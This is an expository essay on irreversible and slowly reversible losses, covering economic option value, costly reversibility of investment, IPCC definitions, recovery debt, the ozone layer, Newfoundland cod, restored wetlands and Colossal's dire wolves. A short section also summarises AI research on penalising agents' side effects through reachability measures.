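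It isn't clear how often this exception matters. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, argue that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise.

Few researchers have measured what waiting is worth in real environmental decisions. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Committing to the improvement at once meant giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more, and people valued that chance at over 75% of what they would pay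 on average. The survey was small and the payments were hypothetical, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

### Selling at a loss

Most business equipment resells for less than it cost. Abel and Eberly (1996), in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, model a firm that buys capital, such as machinery, at one price and can sell it only at a lower one. The gap between the two prices measures how irreversible the purchase is. If a machine bought for 100 resells for 100, the purchase is fully reversible. If it resells for 70, undoing the purchase costs 30, and if it has no resale value, the firm recovers nothing.

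Abel and Eberly take a firm that doesn't know how its business will go and calculate its user cost of capital, which is roughly what it costs the firm to have a machine for a given period. The gap between the buying and selling prices creates two user costs, a higher one for buying and a lower one for selling. The firm should buy another machine when that machine would bring in more than the higher cost, and sell one when its least useful machine brings in less than the lower cost. Between the two it should do nothing, even if it owns more or fewer machines than it would choose if it were starting afresh. When the buying and selling prices are equal, so are the two user costs, and the firm adjusts to every change in its business.

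In the working-paper version, Abel and Eberly report that even with a small gap between the purchase and resale prices, the user costs are closer to those of a firm that can never sell than to those of a firm that can sell without loss. A plausible explanation is that a firm that would lose a little by selling won't sell as soon as business dips, because business may recover and the firm would then have to buy the machine back at full price. The firm knows this when it first buys, so it buys more carefully. Even when a purchase is 90% refundable, a firm may therefore need to be much more cautious than one would expect from a possible 10% loss.

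For the town, by contrast, a cost of undoing below 20 did not change the decision. The town gets its news once and then knows everything it needs to know, whereas the firm remains uncertain and might have to reverse its decision many times. People who plan to correct their mistakes as they go are often in the firm's position, so modest costs of reversal can matter a great deal to them.

Economists still use this approach. Baley and Blanco (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, treat irreversibility as a gap between purchase and resale prices, and use data on individual investments to estimate its size. Bai, Li and colleagues, in *Does Costly Reversibility Matter for U.S. Public Firms?*, found that 92.75% of firms' investments were positive and only 5.79% were negative, meaning that the firm reduced its capital. They see this as strong evidence that reversing an investment is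 costly. The evidence is suggestive, but firms that are growing or replacing worn-out machines would buy more often than they sell in any case.

When reversing an investment is costly, firms can end up with either more or less capital than they otherwise would. The fear of being stuck with unwanted machines makes firms buy fewer, but firms that do get stuck own more than they want. Abel and Eberly (1999) call this second effect the "hangover effect" in *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, and either effect can be larger. Similarly, a government that approves few dams because they are so hard to remove might still end up with too many because it never removes any.

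### Paying to keep options open

Sunstein has tried to turn option value into a principle that governments could follow, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In a later summary, Sunstein describes it as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. Under this principle, governments should do more to prevent harms that are effectively final than harms that they could reverse at some cost. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies the idea to public health as well, including the overuse of antibiotics. (He also offers a second reading of irreversibility, which concerns the loss of unique goods.)

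One of his examples comes from the American judge Richard Posner. If governments wait for better evidence about climate change before they cut emissions, greenhouse gases will build up in the meantime, and some will remain in the air for centuries. Posner compares modest cuts now to buying an option, because they would make it cheaper to slow or stop the warming later.

However, precaution also closes options. If governments make companies replace their power plants and warming turns out to be mild, nobody can get the money back. Restrictions on fossil fuels may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which could also cause irreversible harm. A court that blocks a logging road to protect a forest may also keep out the crews who would have removed diseased trees, and the infection may spread. When every choice closes some options, a rule against irreversible harm could forbid every choice.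 Some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility are reasons to invest less in cutting emissions.

Sunstein raises this objection himself and accepts most of it. He writes that policymakers often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and must compare how likely and how large the losses are on each side. Waiting makes sense when the losses from delay are very small. In 2008, he judged that the irreversible damage from warming justified the irreversible spending needed for larger cuts in emissions.

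This reply is sensible, but it makes the principle less useful. Precautionary principles appeal to officials partly because they seem to offer guidance when nobody can estimate the risks, but Sunstein's version requires officials to estimate the risks on both sides. It then only advises them to include the value of flexibility in the comparison. That advice is still useful, because an official who compared only average values would have developed the town's site too early.

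Two irreversible losses may also differ in how much they matter. Fisher considers the objection that if a country doesn't dam the Grand Canyon, it may burn coal for electricity instead, and burning coal is irreversible too. He replies that other fuels can easily replace that coal, while the canyon may have no good substitute.

Fisher describes several economic models in which a government decides how much to invest in cutting emissions before it learns how harmful warming will be. In one of Kolstad's models, the government's inability to recover its investment significantly affected the best policy, but its inability to take back its emissions did not. The model in effect assumed that people could correct over-emission after noticing it, because a government that had invested too little could make up for it by investing a little more later and never had reason to remove gas from the air.

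Fisher and Narain instead assumed that a damaging change in the climate becomes more likely as greenhouse gas accumulates. In their model, the difficulty of recovering the investment still discourages early spending, but early spending also makes the damaging change less likely, so the combined effect could be to either raise or lower early investment. Under certain conditions, the longer the gas stays in the atmosphere, the more the government should invest at the start. Fisher thinks this model is closer to physical reality, though he acknowledges that the policy advice depends heavily on such assumptions.

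Somebody also has to pay for the option, and it may not be the people who benefit most. Sunstein notes that poor countries stand to gain more than rich ones from action on climate change, but can't easily afford strict limits on their own emissions. He adds that people sometimes do better by giving up flexibility. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and a government might likewise want to bind itself against lobbyists or its own short-sightedness. If the town's residents expect a future council to sell the wild site to the first developer who asks, they may prefer to protect it permanently, even though they couldn't then develop it if it proved to be worth only 10.

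## Losses that take generations to recover

Some losses recover slowly no matter how much money is spent. On the lower slope of the cleared hillside, where the soil stayed in place, the forest would grow back on its own in four hundred years, and even a rich town could do little to speed it up. Most people in the valley would still call the loss irreversible. Whether they are right depends on the time horizon, meaning how soon recovery must happen to count.

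### How the IPCC changed its definition

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report has two versions of its glossary definition of "irreversible", which compares recovery time with the time the damage took. The 2013 physical science volume requires recovery to take "significantly longer" than the damage and gives the timescale of interest as "centennial to millennial". The later synthesis report replaces "significantly" with "substantially", perhaps because scientists use "significant" for the result of a statistical test.

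The definition mentions a timescale but only compares recovery time with the time the damage took, which leads to odd results. If an oil spill ruins a beach in one day and the beach recovers in two years, the damage is irreversible under the definition, because recovery took about seven hundred times as long. If farmers wear out a plain's soil over a thousand years and new soil takes another thousand to form, the loss is reversible, even though some forty generations will have to do without the soil. A sensible reader would use the definition's second sentence to exclude the oil spill, but the glossary doesn't explain how the two sentences fit together.

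In its Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, the IPCC instead compared recovery time with "the time scale of interest". Over a century, the loss of the soil is irreversible, but the spill is reversible because recovery takes only a few years.

The new definition is better for most purposes, because someone deciding whether to risk a loss needs to know how long it would last. But the old one usefully compared how fast damage happens with how fast it heals. When damage happens much faster, people have little time to notice it before they have to live with it for a long time. The new entry also omits the words "centennial to millennial", so readers have to supply a timescale themselves.

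### Political and ethical horizons

Buhr and colleagues found that 54.9% of the articles they analysed described irreversibility or reversibility on a scale of decades, centuries or millennia. Another 18.7% gave no clear timescale, or used loose phrases such as "on human timescales".

A loss can be irreversible on the "political" time horizon used in research on climate tipping points but reversible on the "ethical" one. If an ice sheet would need 3,000 years to regrow, its loss is irreversible on the political horizon of less than 100 years and on an ethical horizon of 1,000 years, but reversible on an ethical horizon of 10,000 years.

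More losses count as reversible over a longer planning horizon, even though people usually choose a long horizon because they care about distant generations. A planner who looked ahead ten million years could call almost any damage to the living world temporary.

The difficulty comes from using one time horizon for two purposes: setting how far ahead harms matter, and setting how soon recovery must come to help those harmed. Someone can consistently make the first horizon very long and the second short. In a 2008 paper on climate tipping elements, Timothy Lenton and colleagues also used two horizons, but neither was a deadline for recovery. Their political horizon was the period in which people's decisions could still determine whether a threshold is crossed, and their ethical horizon was how far ahead the consequences should count.

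Buhr and colleagues see a similar danger in calling glacier loss reversible because ice can return on geological timescales. They warn that the claim amounts to "declaring biodiversity dispensable" if species die out in the meantime. They also note that researchers who use the word "reversible" may be thinking in centuries, while the managers who read their work think in years or decades.

### The chance of return within a stated time

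A yes-or-no label hides how close a loss came to the line. The economists Charles Perrings and William Brock, in *Irreversibility in Economics* (2009), offer a graded alternative: the probability that a system returns to its earlier state within a stated time. If that probability is zero at every horizon, however long, the loss is strictly irreversible. (This sets aside freak chances, like that of a litre of air gathering in half of its box.)

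Four invented losses show what the measure adds.

| Loss | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forest certain to return in year 80 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A fish stock with a 1% chance of returning each year | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| A forest that will return in year 80 if its soil held, which is 60% likely | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
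| An extinct frog | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over fifty years, both forests look the same as the frog. Over five centuries, the first forest and the fish look almost equally safe, although the people who depend on the fish can't plan around a recovery date. The second forest's chance of recovery stays at 60% however long we wait, because the doubt is about whether it will return at all. A single figure for "recovery time" would not show these differences.

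The measure has no built-in time horizon, so its user has to choose one or report results for several. It also counts all returns within the horizon equally, so if the horizon is a century, a return next year counts the same as a return in year 99.

### Discounted reachability

Another measure scores a recovery higher the sooner it happens. It comes from research on how to stop AI systems from causing needless damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has a simple task, such as crossing a room, and loses points for disrupting its surroundings. Its designers want it to walk around a vase even though they didn't think to include the vase in its objective.

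Discounted reachability measures how easily the agent can get from its present state to another state, such as the one it started in. If the agent needs N steps and the discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1, the score is γ^N. The score ranges from 0, if the agent can never reach the state, to 1, if it is already there. When the number of steps is uncertain, the score is the average of γ^N under the agent's best plan. If γ is 1, delay doesn't lower the score, which is then the probability of ever reaching the state.

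Krakovna and colleagues counted moves in small grid worlds and set γ to 0.99 and 1 in their experiments. The same formula works when counting years instead of moves. With γ at 0.97, a state that takes ten years to recover scores about 0.74, and one that takes a hundred years scores about 0.05.

| γ | Back after 10 years | After 100 years | After 400 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.000005 | 0 |
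| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hillside forest, which takes four hundred years to recover, counts as effectively extinct in the first row and mostly safe in the third, although the facts about the forest are the same in both.

Suppose the forest would provide the same benefit every year, and each year's benefit counts γ times as much as the previous year's. The benefits of all years together are then worth 1/(1 − γ) times the first year's. If the forest is missing for the first N years, the lost benefits are worth (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) times the first year's, which is a share of 1 − γ^N of the total. So a score of 0.05 (γ^100 = 0.05) means that losing the forest for a century removes 95% of its total value, and all later centuries together account for the remaining 5%.

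The choice of discount factor is an ethical judgement. With an annual factor of 0.97, the weight given to a year halves about every 23 years, so each generation counts for roughly half as much as its parents' generation. An official who used this factor would also give over five times as much weight to the difference between recovery now and recovery in ten years (0.26) as to the difference between recovery in a century and no recovery at all (0.05).

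Some reasons to discount don't involve valuing people less because they are born later. Something else might destroy the forest before it finished growing, or nobody might be left to enjoy it. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity wouldn't survive, which corresponds to the row for 0.999. Critics such as the economist William Nordhaus argued for a higher rate, more in line with how people save and invest. Setting γ to 1 is also a judgement, and one that people living through the wait wouldn't accept, because it treats a recovery that takes ten thousand years as no worse than one that takes a week.

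The score also doesn't distinguish a delayed return from an unlikely one. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97, a certain return after a hundred years scores about the same as a 5% chance of an immediate return. These cases need different responses, patience in the first and a backup plan in the second, so anyone using the score should also report the probability of return.

### What became of the measure

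Krakovna and colleagues found that penalizing an agent for making its starting state unreachable worked poorly. The agent receives the full penalty the first time it does something it can't undo, so after breaking one of a hundred vases, it has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or to one side, where it could still be moved. Neither push could be undone exactly, so both drew the full penalty, and the agent took the shorter route, which left the box in the corner.

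Their remedy, relative reachability, penalizes the agent for the average drop in reachability across all the states it could otherwise have reached. The corner cuts off more states than the side does, so with this penalty the agent took the longer, safer route. The method was a proof of concept, since comparing every pair of states is impractical outside very small worlds. The measure also can't detect losses that are prohibitively costly to reverse, because discounted reachability is nearly perfect whenever the agent could return in one step, whatever the cost of that step.

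Later researchers looked at the goals an agent could pursue rather than the states it could reach. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other objectives. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's method, replacing its fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts as the system runs. This provides guarantees about how often the agent breaks its limits.

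Recent work also deals with AI agents that edit files, change databases and send messages. The system in *POLAR* (2026) gives each proposed action a graded reversibility score. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead sorts actions into five classes. An action is exactly restorable only if it leaves a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A weaker class allows the restored state to differ from the earlier one by a small, agreed amount.

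The longer people wait to undo a change in these systems, the more they have built on it, and γ doesn't capture this effect of delay. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy, the original text came back, but any edits a colleague had made since the copy was saved disappeared. If farmers have settled the cleared hillside for two centuries, bringing back the forest means taking their fields.

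### Recovery debt

*Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) defines the recovery debt as the yearly shortfall in an ecosystem's life or functions after the disturbance has stopped. On a graph, it is the area between a flat line at the undisturbed level and the rising line of the recovering site.

Suppose clearing a forest reduces its bird species from 100 to 20, and the number then climbs evenly back to 100 over eighty years. The shortfall averages 40 species over that time, for a total of 3,200 "species-years". If instead 60 of the missing species return evenly over the first twenty years and the last 20 over the next sixty, recovery still takes eighty years, but the total shortfall is half as large, at 1,600 species-years. The date of full recovery is therefore a poor measure of how much people will miss in the meantime.

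Moreno-Mateos and colleagues collected data from 348 studies covering 3,035 plots in forests, grasslands, wetlands, rivers, lakes and seas. People had damaged most of these places through farming, logging, mining, overfishing or pollution, and the team included some damaged by hurricanes for comparison.

| What the studies measured | Average yearly shortfall | Average time since recovery began |
|---|---|---|
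| Abundance of organisms | 46–51% | 22 years |
| Species diversity | 27–33% | 16 years |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% | 24 years |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% | 14 years |

Former mines had the largest shortfalls in diversity (32–45%) and carbon (39–62%), and places polluted by excess nutrients had the largest shortfall in abundance (52–63%). Ecosystems hit by hurricanes had the smallest shortfalls in diversity, carbon and nitrogen, after only two to seven years of recovery.

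Moreno-Mateos and colleagues warn that their studies varied widely and that simple counts probably understate the damage. But they also raised their estimate of the damage by treating excess as harm. In more than a third of the measurements, the recovering site began with more of something than the reference site, as when young growth crowds a clearing. Counting this as harm is reasonable for nitrogen in a polluted lake, but less obviously so for insects in a young wood. The abundance figure therefore partly reflects how different the sites were from undisturbed ones, and doesn't simply mean that half of the animals and plants were missing. Half of the measurements also came from roughly the first nine years of recovery, which is too early to tell whether a forest will ever fully return.

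An earlier synthesis of 240 studies, *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems* (2009), reached the more optimistic conclusion that recovery can be much faster than the centuries or millennia some had predicted, although forests took longest. The two findings are compatible, because a place can recover within a few decades and still accumulate a large debt in the meantime. Debt can also be measured over short periods. *Resilience to Hurricanes Is High in Mangrove Blue Carbon Forests* (2025) uses the average carbon exchange of Everglades mangroves in the year before a hurricane as a baseline and adds up the shortfall over the four years after it.

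"Debt" is a slightly misleading word, because later recovery doesn't make up for the earlier loss. When the last bird species returns in year eighty, the forest is whole again, but it was still poorer for eighty years. For this reason, Moreno-Mateos and colleagues reject the policy of letting developers destroy one habitat if they restore another. Even if every restoration eventually succeeded, there would always be some places still recovering, and the world would be poorer by their combined shortfall.

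### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, is the best-known example of a slow recovery still in progress. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

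Nobody had a practical way to remove CFCs from the upper atmosphere, so the remedy was to stop emitting them and wait. CFC-11, one of the most important, is broken down only by sunlight high in the atmosphere, and an average molecule lasts about fifty years.

The ozone layer has been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades, according to the head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), quoted by Wang (2026) in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2025 Antarctic hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million from 1990 to 2010.

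One good year is weak evidence of recovery, however. Weather caused a greater loss of ozone in 2026, although NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, considers the long-term recovery still on track. Kovac (2026) reports in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* that extreme weather, which climate change is making more common, may be slowing the recovery.

Manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone, but some of them trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons as well.

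### Newfoundland's northern cod

For centuries, fishing crews caught cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. The catch peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock later collapsed, and in July 1992 the Canadian government closed the commercial fishery for what it said would be two years. About 30,000 people lost their jobs.

Canada's closure of the cod fishery lasted thirty-two years, with exceptions for small inshore fisheries. Scientists still argue about how much of the slow recovery is due to that fishing, to a shortage of capelin (the small fish that cod eat) or to other causes. The stock grew for about a decade from the mid-2000s and then stalled. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised the quota to 38,000 for 2025, less than a twentieth of the 1968 catch.

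The fishery reopened after changes in both the cod stock and the way it was assessed. In 2023, government scientists extended their assessment to include data back to the 1950s and lowered the level below which they considered the stock to be in serious danger. By the new standard, the cod had left the "critical" zone in about 2016 and were now in the "cautious" zone, which is below "healthy". The revision may well be sound, but it improved the stock's classification without any increase in the number of cod.

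### Replacing lost mammals

Recovery through evolution is far slower. In *Mammal diversity will take millions of years to recover from the current biodiversity crisis* (2018), Matt Davis, Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning asked how long evolution would need to make up for the mammals that have died out since the last ice age and those likely to die out in the future.

Losses of mammals can be measured by phylogenetic diversity, the combined length of all the branches of the evolutionary tree, instead of by the number of species. If a species split from its nearest living relative ten million years ago, its extinction removes ten million years of separate history, while the loss of one of two shrew species that split recently removes very little. By this measure, the extinction of more than 300 mammal species has already erased over 2.5 billion years of evolutionary history.

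Davis and colleagues then simulated how new branches would grow on the mammal family tree, optimistically assuming that extinction rates would fall to their pre-human level within fifty years. Mammals would need three to five million years to regain the diversity they are likely to lose in those fifty years, and five to seven million to regain what they had before modern humans. New species would restore the total length of the branches, but the loss of each extinct species, including the giant ground sloths, would remain strictly irreversible.

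The three cases have widely different scores. For the ozone layer and the cod, the recovery time starts in the year of the main correction.

| Case | Main correction | Full recovery | Wait | Score at γ = 0.97 | Score at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ozone | 1987 treaty | About 2066 | 79 years | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Northern cod | 1992 closure | No reliable date | Over 33 years | Below 0.37 | Below 0.97 |
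| Mammal diversity | None yet on the scale assumed | After 5–7 million years | 5–7 million years | 0 | 0 |

The mammals' scores aren't exactly zero, but with a discount factor of 0.999, the first nonzero digit would come more than two thousand places after the decimal point. At any discount rate people use in practice, the mammals' recovery counts the same as no recovery.

### Those who die before recovery

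A Newfoundland fisher who lost work at 45 was 77 when the commercial fishery reopened. Someone who was 20 when scientists reported the ozone hole would be 101 in 2066. The loss is final for anyone who dies before the recovery, even if the fish or the ozone returns in full a year later. The same is true for people who live and die between the collapse of a civilisation and its revival.

A slow-recovery loss always includes a strictly irreversible one, because the years without the thing cannot be recovered. Those who caused the damage can sometimes soften it by leaving the people who live through those years something else of value. Canada, for example, paid many of the fishery's workers for a time. But a generation that notices the harm too late cannot help the victims who have already died.

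The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out a difficulty in treating later generations as victims. If a country decides to use up its resources, people will live differently, meet different partners and have different children. Two centuries later, everyone alive in the poorer country owes their existence to that decision, so it hasn't made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit still thought the decision was wrong, and most people agree. Recovery debt avoids this problem because it measures what is missing without identifying who goes without it. For the same reason, it can't show whether a loss falls on one generation or is spread over ten.

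Buhr and colleagues argue that people should choose the relevant time horizon through democratic deliberation, since the choice affects justice between generations and between species. That seems better than leaving it to whoever defines the terms. But most of the people who would live through a four-hundred-year recovery haven't been born yet and can't take part. Today's participants would pay for the correction without living to see the result.

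Long recoveries also outlast people's memories of what they lost. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers tends to treat the fish stocks of its early career as normal and measure decline from that level. A Newfoundlander born in 1992 grew up with almost no commercial cod fishery and might well regard a quota of 38,000 tonnes as a recovery.

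## Losses that can be restored only in part

The company that replanted the hillside it had cleared gave the town below a new wood, but it did not restore the old forest. It might still say that it had "made good the loss", but people use that phrase to mean several different things.

### Restoration, substitution and compensation

In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot imagines owning a garden sculpture too fragile to move. The local council wants to lay sewer pipes where it stands, and the council's engineer promises a replacement that no expert could tell from the original.

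Once workers have smashed a sculpture in someone's garden, nobody can restore it, because restoration would mean giving the owner that same sculpture back. A replica would be a substitute, a different object that does some or all of the same job. Money from the council would be compensation. It would do nothing for the garden, but it might leave the owner no worse off overall.

Environmental recovery and compensation for the people harmed can each happen without the other. If a river recovers forty years after a factory poisoned it, that does nothing for fishers who lost their living and have since died. If the factory had paid the fishers well, the river would still have been dead for forty years. Sunstein quotes a 1987 decision in which the US Supreme Court said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". The Court didn't explain why, but one plausible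 reason is that the money goes to people, while much of the damage is to the environment itself.

Developers often describe substitution as restoration. For example, a builder who fills in a marsh and digs a new one two miles away may say that the marsh has been restored.

### What is still missing

A residual loss is whatever restoration can't bring back. Its size depends on what people valued about the thing they lost. They may have valued its function (what it did), its composition (what it was made of, such as the mix of species), its origin (how it came to exist) or its continuity (its unbroken existence as the same thing).

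Suppose a replanted wood performs 90% of the old forest's functions and has 60% of its species. It lacks the old forest's wild origin and continuity, because the forest was felled and people planted the new wood. If each feature has a weight w and a restored share r, the remaining loss is the sum of w × (1 − r) over all features. Four people with different (invented) weights would judge the same wood very differently.

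| Who is judging | Function | Composition | Origin | Continuity | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood engineer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| A botanist | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| A lover of wilderness | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 64% |
| Someone whose grandparents lie under the old trees | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 91% |

If the company had instead let the forest grow back by itself, with all its species, the first three people would eventually have regained everything they valued in it, but the last would still be missing 90% of what mattered. So even a forest that eventually recovers completely is only partly restored for someone who valued the original trees.

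### Restored wetlands after a century

Ecologists have measured function and composition in many restored wetlands. North Americans spent over $70 billion in about twenty years trying to restore more than three million hectares of wetland, according to *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012). The paper combined 124 studies of 621 restored or newly created wetlands and 556 less disturbed reference wetlands. The oldest project sites had been recovering for a century.

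Water levels and flooding returned to normal almost at once, although the studies followed them for only 10 to 15 years. Vertebrates caught up with the reference wetlands within five years, and invertebrates came close in five to ten. Plants took about thirty years to show no statistically significant difference from the reference wetlands, and on average they remained below the reference level even after a century.

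| What the studies measured | Time since restoration | Level compared with reference wetlands | Data behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological structure (abundance and variety of plants and animals) | 100 years | 77% | 2 studies, 3 sites |
| Biogeochemical function (storage and cycling of carbon, nitrogen and other elements) | 50–100 years | 74% | 2 studies, 7 wetlands |
| Carbon stored in the soil | 20 years | 50% | 6 studies, 21 wetlands |

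The first two figures are the best known, but they rest on very few old wetlands. There is much more evidence that recovery varies from place to place. Wetlands fed by rivers or tides recovered within about thirty years, while those in inland hollows had not recovered after fifty. In cold climates, biogeochemical function had reached only 53% after fifty years. Wetlands larger than 100 hectares recovered faster than small ones.

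Moreno-Mateos and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortfall. The wetlands may need more time, in which case this is a slow-recovery loss. Or they may have settled into a different stable state and will never return to the old one, in which case the loss is only partly restorable. Soil carbon rose a little and then levelled off below the reference level, which favours the second explanation. But *Interannual Variability in Greenhouse Gas Emissions Challenges Post‐Restoration Net Sink Predictions*, a 2026 study of wetlands in California's Delta, found that older restored sites had more carbon and nitrogen in their soil than recent ones. That looks like slow recovery, though a handful of sites is too few to show which explanation is right.

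*Terrestrial ecosystem restoration increases biodiversity and reduces its variability* (Atkinson, Brudvig and colleagues, 2022) combined 83 studies of restoration on land. Restored sites had 20% more biodiversity than unrestored degraded sites, but 13% less than reference sites. Older projects were no closer to the reference level than younger ones. However, half of the restored sites were seven years old or younger, so this is weak evidence about what happens after a century.

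The most recent review, *A Global Review of Salt Marsh Restoration* (De Lauretis, De Battisti and colleagues, 2026), used 492 measurements from 34 studies and found that most methods brought marshes close to natural conditions on average. This average can hide large differences from natural marshes, so the result is not necessarily better than the 2012 one. The review compared sites using the natural logarithm of the restored value divided by the natural value, so a score of zero means no difference. A marsh with half the natural number of snails scores −0.69 and one with twice the natural number scores +0.69, so they average zero even though neither is like a natural marsh. Results varied widely in both directions and were no closer to natural in older projects, the oldest of which was 33 years old.

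De Lauretis and colleagues also allow that, as the climate changes, a marsh that functions well with a new mix of species may be a valid outcome. Someone who accepts this gives more weight to function and less to species composition, and so will find a smaller residual loss in the same marsh.

### Colossal's dire wolves

In April 2025, the Texas company Colossal Biosciences said that it had reversed an extinction, the standard example of a loss that nobody can undo. Its announcement, *Colossal Announces World’s First De-Extinction* (2025), proclaimed "the rebirth of the once extinct dire wolf", a large predator that died out in the Americas some 12,000 years ago.

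Unlike the frog from the hillside, the dire wolf left some DNA behind. The preprint *On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf* describes genomes from two animals, one more than 13,000 years old and the other more than 72,000. The researchers read each position an average of 3.4 times in one genome and 12.8 times in the other. They include Ben Lamm and Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief executive and chief scientist.

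Colossal made its "dire wolves" by editing grey wolf cells, not by building an animal from these genomes. According to Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to 'De-extinct' Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started*, Colossal's scientists took blood cells from a grey wolf and made 20 edits at 14 places in the DNA. They moved the edited nuclei into dogs' egg cells and implanted dozens of the resulting embryos in surrogate dogs, which gave birth to three pups. The company says 15 of the edits match dire wolf DNA. Others use variants already found in grey wolves to produce traits such as a white coat and large size.

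The two species' genomes differ by about 12 million letters. If each of the 15 matching edits changed one letter, Colossal removed about one in 800,000 of the differences. That fraction probably understates how much the animals resemble dire wolves, because many of the differences have little effect on the body, but nobody knows which of the remaining differences mattered.

Specialists rejected the claim within days. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global list of threatened species, has a Canid Specialist Group for wild dogs and their relatives. The group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. The group saw no evidence that the pups differed from grey wolves in body or behaviour in the ways dire wolves did. It added that the mammoths and giant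 ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are gone, and that grey wolves now fill their place as predators. Philip Seddon, who chaired the working group that wrote the IUCN's guidelines on de-extinction, told the Science Media Centre in New Zealand that "for now extinction really is forever". Even Tom Gilbert, a geneticist who advises Colossal, described the result as "a dog with 20 edits".

Shapiro agreed with much of this. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* quotes her as saying that nobody can bring back anything identical to a lost species, and that the animals are "grey wolves with 20 edits". She defended the name "dire wolf" by arguing that one can define a species by its appearance, whereas most biologists ask whether animals can interbreed and produce fertile young. Colossal Biosciences then repeated that it had brought back the dire wolf, although its *IUCN SSC Alignment*,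 which argues that the project meets the IUCN's guidelines, makes the much smaller claim that the pups are "proxy dire wolves", or substitutes.

On December 1, 2026, Colossal announced two more pups, which it made by editing the same genes in cells from a second grey wolf. The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026) reports that the two oldest animals now weigh about 60 kilograms, a third more than an average grey wolf and in line with estimates from dire wolf fossils. This is some evidence that they resemble dire wolves in size, though a few unedited grey wolves grow as large. Lamm still says that "they are dire wolves" and that the dispute is only about words.

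Colossal's "dire wolves" can't yet reproduce. All five are genetically male, and National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026) reports that Khaleesi, which developed outwardly female anatomy, is infertile. Colossal plans to make fertile females and eventually let the pack breed. It would ideally use DNA from 50 wolves, but has used DNA from only two so far. It doesn't intend to release any of the animals into the wild. Shapiro argued in a 2015 book that de-extinction succeeds only if it produces a wild population.

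### What would count as undoing the extinction

Lamm is partly right that the dispute is about words, but what people mean by undoing the extinction makes a practical difference. The five parameters of undoing help show where they disagree.

One possible baseline is the world of 13,000 years ago, when packs of dire wolves hunted prey that is now extinct. Restoring that world would require mammoths, sloths and a great deal of open land as well as wolves. Another possible baseline is the world as it would be today if people had done no harm. That world might not contain any dire wolves, because they may have died out for lack of prey regardless of what people did.

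Only one company, Colossal, is attempting the work. Its animals depend on its staff and fences, so they are less secure than a population that can survive without a firm staying in business. Today's tools allow a few dozen genetic edits, but later ones may allow millions. If someone eventually writes a complete dire wolf genome into a living cell, the remaining genetic difference could become very small. Money and time might therefore reduce the genetic part of the loss, but they are less likely to recover whatever dire wolf pups learned from their parents, since fossils don't preserve it. Colossal's staff raised its first pups by bottle.

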